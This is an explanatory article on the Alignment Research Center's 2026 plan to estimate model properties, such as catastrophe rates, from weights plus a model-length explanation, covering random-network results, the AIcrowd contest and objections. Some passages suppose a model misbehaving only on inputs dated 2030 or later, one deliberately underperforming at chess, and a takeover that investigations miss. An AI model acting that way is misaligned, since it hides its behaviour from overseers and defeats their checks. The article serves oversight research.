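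Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, still expects explanations to help developers train models on the causes of good results and not just the results. In *Returning to ARC* he writes that ARC has spent little time on this use of them recently, because finding explanations will probably be the harder part.

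## Explanations as long as the model

In 2026 ARC changed its plan so that it could avoid capacity allocation, the problem of deciding which parts of a model's behaviour a limited explanation should cover. It now wants a single explanation of the whole model, about as long as the model itself. For a model with a trillion weights, the explanation would contain roughly a trillion numbers. An algorithm, rather than a person, would use it to estimate properties of the model, such as how often the model will cause a catastrophe.

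ARC writes this algorithm as G<sub>m</sub>(X|π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the amount of computation available. The previous version, G(X|π), had no m, so any detail that affected the answer had to be in π. Now π only has to record the structure the model has learned, and the algorithm works out the rest, more finely as m increases. If the weights are random, there is no structure to record and π can be empty.

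An example from the Alignment Research Center shows how this divides the work between the explanation and the algorithm. A circuit has 100 true-or-false inputs, and a simple estimate is that it outputs TRUE half the time. The real figure is 49%, because only the first ten inputs affect the output and the circuit happens to output TRUE for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation would include the fact that only ten inputs matter, but not the 49%, because there is no reason for that number. The algorithm would find it by checking the 1,024 combinations. If it had time to check only 512, it would assume that half of the rest give TRUE. Its typical error would then be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for an estimate from 512 random samples.

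A copy of the weights would be short enough to serve as π, but it would be useless, because the algorithm already has the weights. The algorithm needs a faster way to get answers from them than running the model many times. ARC therefore judges an explanation by how accurate the estimates are for a given amount of computation. It doesn't penalize length as long as π is no longer than the model, up to a constant factor. ARC sets this limit partly because it wants to build π during training, using a similar amount of computation. It also argues that it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to have far more structure than its own length could hold.

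Some questions need extra advice. Someone who searches 1,024 questions about a random network for the most surprising answer can expect to find one that had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, and no structure in the network explains it. ARC therefore allows about n extra bits of advice for a question that takes n bits to specify, which is 10 bits here. Surprise accounting applies the same rate of correction for searching.

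### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges estimates against random sampling. Averaging a model's outputs on N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by N. According to the *matching sampling principle*, an algorithm that analyses the weights can always do at least as well for the same amount of computation.

In ARC's version, every type of network M has an estimator G, and every setting θ of its weights has an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. For every tolerance ε above zero, the estimator then meets three conditions:

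1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its error is no greater than that of 1/ε² random samples: E<sub>c</sub>[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E<sub>c</sub>[Var<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)]].
3. It is *mechanistic*, which means roughly that it derives its estimate from the structure of the network.

For example, when ε is 0.01, the estimator has to match the accuracy of 10,000 samples in about the time it takes to run the network 10,000 times.

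The input has two parts, x and c, because otherwise π could just contain the answer. The estimator averages over x, and the context c determines which average it has to estimate. Since c is random and π cannot depend on it, π would have to contain a separate answer for every possible context. A 100-bit context has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible values, far too many to list.

Under the principle, the estimator only has to match sampling, because some of a network's behaviour has no structure to exploit. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. ARC also proposes a stronger version, in which finding π takes no more computation than training the model, up to a constant factor. If finding π took as much computation as training, developing a model would take twice as much computation.

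The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition, so the principle is not yet a precise conjecture. ARC illustrates the idea by asking how many whole numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, or 1,073,741,824, have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 has three, since it is 2 × 2 × 3. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers at random and finds that 516 have an even number.

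- **Sampling** assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. It gives an estimate of 51.6%, or about 554 million.
- **Mechanistic estimation** starts from the presumption that half of the numbers have an even number of prime factors and that one number's result reveals nothing about another's. The 516 successes are 16 more than expected, so the estimate rises by 16, from 536,870,912 to 536,870,928.

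If the results behave like independent coin tosses, the starting estimate of one half is typically off by only about 16,000 numbers. Sampling would need around a billion samples to be as accurate. ARC notes that the independence assumption would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

A mechanistic estimator may still choose at random which cases to check, but it must not assume that the unchecked cases are similar. If its presumptions are wrong, someone has to supply a better argument. For instance, if the question were only about square numbers, an estimate of one half would be badly wrong, and π would need to include the fact that every square has an even number of prime factors.

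### Results for random networks

Wu and colleagues achieved the goal for one kind of network, the multilayer perceptron with random weights. In a multilayer perceptron, each neuron adds up weighted signals from the whole layer before it, then applies a simple function to the total. Their method calculates how each layer changes a few statistics, called *cumulants*, instead of running inputs through the network. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve.

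To reach an expected squared error of about ε² on a network n neurons wide, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². At a width of 1,000, the new method is a thousand times faster, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, neurons that apply polynomial functions, and an error tolerance that is small relative to the width.

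In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the method's squared error was around 1,000 times lower than that of sampling. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)<sup>k</sup>, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is their width and k is the highest order of cumulant. If so, going from two layers to eight at the same width would raise this bound 64-fold for k = 3.

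In 2026, ARC launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve these algorithms. The organisers acknowledge that the existing methods break down as networks get deeper. Entrants could use any method, including sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons in the first phase and 16 layers of 1,024 neurons in the second, which closed on 17 October.

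Published entries used very different methods. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), from the first phase, used the same carefully chosen set of inputs for every network. Its squared error was 2.7 times lower than that of the random-sampling reference, but the method still relies on running inputs through the network. *Everything we tried* (504aldo) describes a second-phase entry based on cumulants up to the third order. That entry stood at about tenth place on the public leaderboard while using a quarter of the allowed computation, so ARC's approach can be competitive at 16 layers if the network is wide.

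The published entries may not be typical. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites an entrant who looked through 1,405 submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, almost none of which had a public description.

These results support only half of ARC's plan. Because the weights are random, π is empty and the algorithm has no learned structure to handle. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stop being random once training begins.

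ARC has made some progress with a non-empty π. In 2025 it studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the last set of weights. Here π contains tables of coefficients that describe how the output depends on the input. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the tables fit within the length limit. ARC believed it could build them during training, but it had not yet found an efficient way to turn them into an estimate in every case.

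### Separating structure from noise

To explain a trained network, π has to record what the network has learned without copying the random details of its weights. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a text, counts both, because the program has to reproduce the noise too. A random text therefore has close to the highest possible complexity for its length, even though there is nothing to explain about it except that it is random.

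ARC looks instead to *sophistication*, which measures only the structured part. Suppose a program p specifies a set S that contains the text x. Picking x out of the set takes another log<sub>2</sub>|S| bits, where |S| is the number of texts in the set. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p for which

length(p) + log<sub>2</sub>|S| ≤ K(x) + a small constant,

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The condition ensures that the bits used to pick out x look random, since any large pattern left in them would allow a shorter description. In the terms of the two-part message, sophistication is the length of the hypothesis alone.

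Grünwald's three sequences of 10,000 bits show the difference:

| Sequence | Kolmogorov complexity | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|
| 0001 repeated | Very low | Very low |
| Fair coin tosses | About 10,000 bits | Very low |
| Random, with four times as many 0s as 1s | About 7,200 bits | At most about 14 bits |

For the coin tosses, S is the set of all sequences of 10,000 bits, which a very short program can specify. For the last sequence, S contains every sequence with the same number of 1s, and stating that number takes about 14 bits. The other 7,200 bits or so are noise.

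Kolmogorov complexity falls whenever a network has a surprising property. If one in 2<sup>k</sup> settings of the weights has the property, a sender can list all the settings that do and give the position of the right one, which saves about k bits. But listing them would take an astronomical amount of time. ARC therefore expects to need versions of complexity and sophistication that limit how long a program may run.

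AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, shows why running time matters. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce all its weights, but running it means repeating the training. A longer program might produce the network faster. ARC tentatively suggests that π could be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

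ARC could also use compression to build the estimator. It would start with a method that works on any program with no efficient compression. It would then compress a structured program as far as possible and apply the method to the result. ARC hopes that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also allow further compression. A shorter description is better here too, but the compressed version has to reproduce the original exactly, so it cannot drop a rare behaviour to save space.

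### Simple facts about the data

A preference for simplicity returns when the inputs come from the real world. ARC points out that no analysis of a model can reveal how often people ask it for homework help, so it would learn such facts from samples. It considers this safe because nothing has optimised the world to look good or to fool people, whereas training has optimised the model's weights to look good and possibly to fool people. Deliberately poisoned data would be an exception.

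Learning about the inputs and then calculating the output can be much more accurate than sampling the output. Suppose inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown average, whose true value is 0, and a model fails on inputs above 3, which is about one input in 740. Estimating the failure rate by counting failures in 1,000 samples typically gives an error of 86%. Using the same samples to estimate the average, then calculating the share of the curve above 3, gives an error of about 10%. This calculation assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve, and a poor fit in the tail could make the result badly wrong.

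In 2025 ARC was willing to leave some facts about computation unexplained, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, but this made it unclear why "the model tells the truth" should not also go unexplained. Under the new plan, only facts about the input data can go unexplained. ARC wants the model's performance to follow from the weights, π and the simplest possible set of facts.

One such fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". Naming two words from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 31 bits. If "Barack" appears 1,000 times and "Obama" always follows, the fact saves up to 15,600 bits.

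"The model always behaves nicely" is also a regularity, but ARC argues that it is about as complex as the model. Stating it as a fact about the inputs would mean supposing that the world draws an input at random, runs the model on it, and draws again if the model does not behave nicely. This fits the test data, but the description contains the whole model. A trillion 16-bit weights take up 16 trillion bits, while a million yes-or-no test results contain at most a million bits of surprise. A simpler set of facts should therefore easily be the better explanation.

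The argument depends on which facts an explanation may take as given. "Prompts that ask for nice behaviour get nice replies" is short and predicts the same test results, but it describes the outputs, and ARC requires an explanation to derive those from the inputs and the weights. This requirement is the main reason such explanations are excluded. The preference for simplicity only rules out attempts to get around the requirement by describing the inputs in terms of the model.

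Simplicity does not rule these out if the language for describing the data has a short name for the model. The estimator already has the weights, so the rule about drawing again might then take only a hundred bits. To rule them out, ARC would have to keep the weights out of that language. Excluding the weights is reasonable for text that people wrote before the model existed, but harder to justify for data the model helped produce, such as its conversations with users.

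A simple fact about the inputs, rather than the model, can also guarantee good behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves only on inputs dated 2030 or later. "No input is dated 2030 or later" is short, true of the test data, and enough to imply that the model behaves well on it. The explanation would still have to include the date check, so the estimate would change if a researcher supposed that later dates could occur, but the researcher would have to think of doing so.

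ARC acknowledges that choosing which facts to learn is a form of capacity allocation. It wants to learn roughly the facts the model has learned, and expects to cover them by learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss. Rare facts could be a problem because they hardly affect the average loss. If the score adds up bits, a fact that matters in only ten cases out of a billion is again worth at most about 277 bits. ARC has not tested this part of the plan and intends to do so once it can explain networks whose inputs have a known distribution.

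### Objections

The main weakness is that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of the central step, turning structure into better estimates. ARC's 2026 overview says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a reply from ARC's side says that ARC cannot yet succeed even for the simplest networks, and that explaining the tiny networks in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone.

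Even if a good explanation exists, it may be impossible to find in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible, meaning a way to scramble a program so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals anything beyond its input-output behaviour. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, π could still contain the unscrambled program, but nobody could recover it from the weights.

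ARC's answer is to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it appears. Suppose a model learns that certain chemicals would improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, and people do not know this. If the same fact is added to π at the same time, an estimate of the harm from the model's plans can account for it. The method would not help with a model whose training nobody had monitored.

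The estimator also relies on π without checking it. ARC accepts this because an algorithm that monitors training would produce π, and the guarantee would hold on average over training runs. Checking π would multiply the estimator's running time by the length of the weights, which is at least a trillion for a model with a trillion weights. ARC does not expect that to be feasible.

Critics also doubt that heuristic arguments can become a formal theory. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, doubts that every surprising mathematical fact has a fairly short explanation. He adds that mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments without anyone creating a formal language for them.

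Another possibility is that heuristic arguments are just logic and statistics used side by side. A quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6, so if these properties were independent, 1 in 24 numbers would have both. The true figure is 1 in 12. The estimate becomes correct once we account for the fact that multiples of 4 and 6 are all even. Half of all numbers are even, and among those, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, which gives 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12. A sceptic can say that this only combines an ordinary logical correction with an ordinary statistical estimate.

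Explaining some behaviour takes both a proof and statistics. For example, one part of a circuit might search for counterexamples to a theorem while another part scrambles its input. We would need a proof to explain why the search never succeeds, and statistics to estimate how often the scrambling part gives a particular result. A theory that covers both would still have gaps, because in any given formal system some true mathematical statements have no proof.

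Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a less than 50% chance that finding these explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

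Even a complete explanation would help only with questions that someone knows how to ask. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked what would happen if a chess model decided not to play well. The reply was that no output would explicitly indicate that the model wasn't trying, but the model's estimated chance of winning would fall. Similarly, an estimate of the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should rise sharply if a model began a takeover, but it would not rise if no investigation would reveal the takeover.
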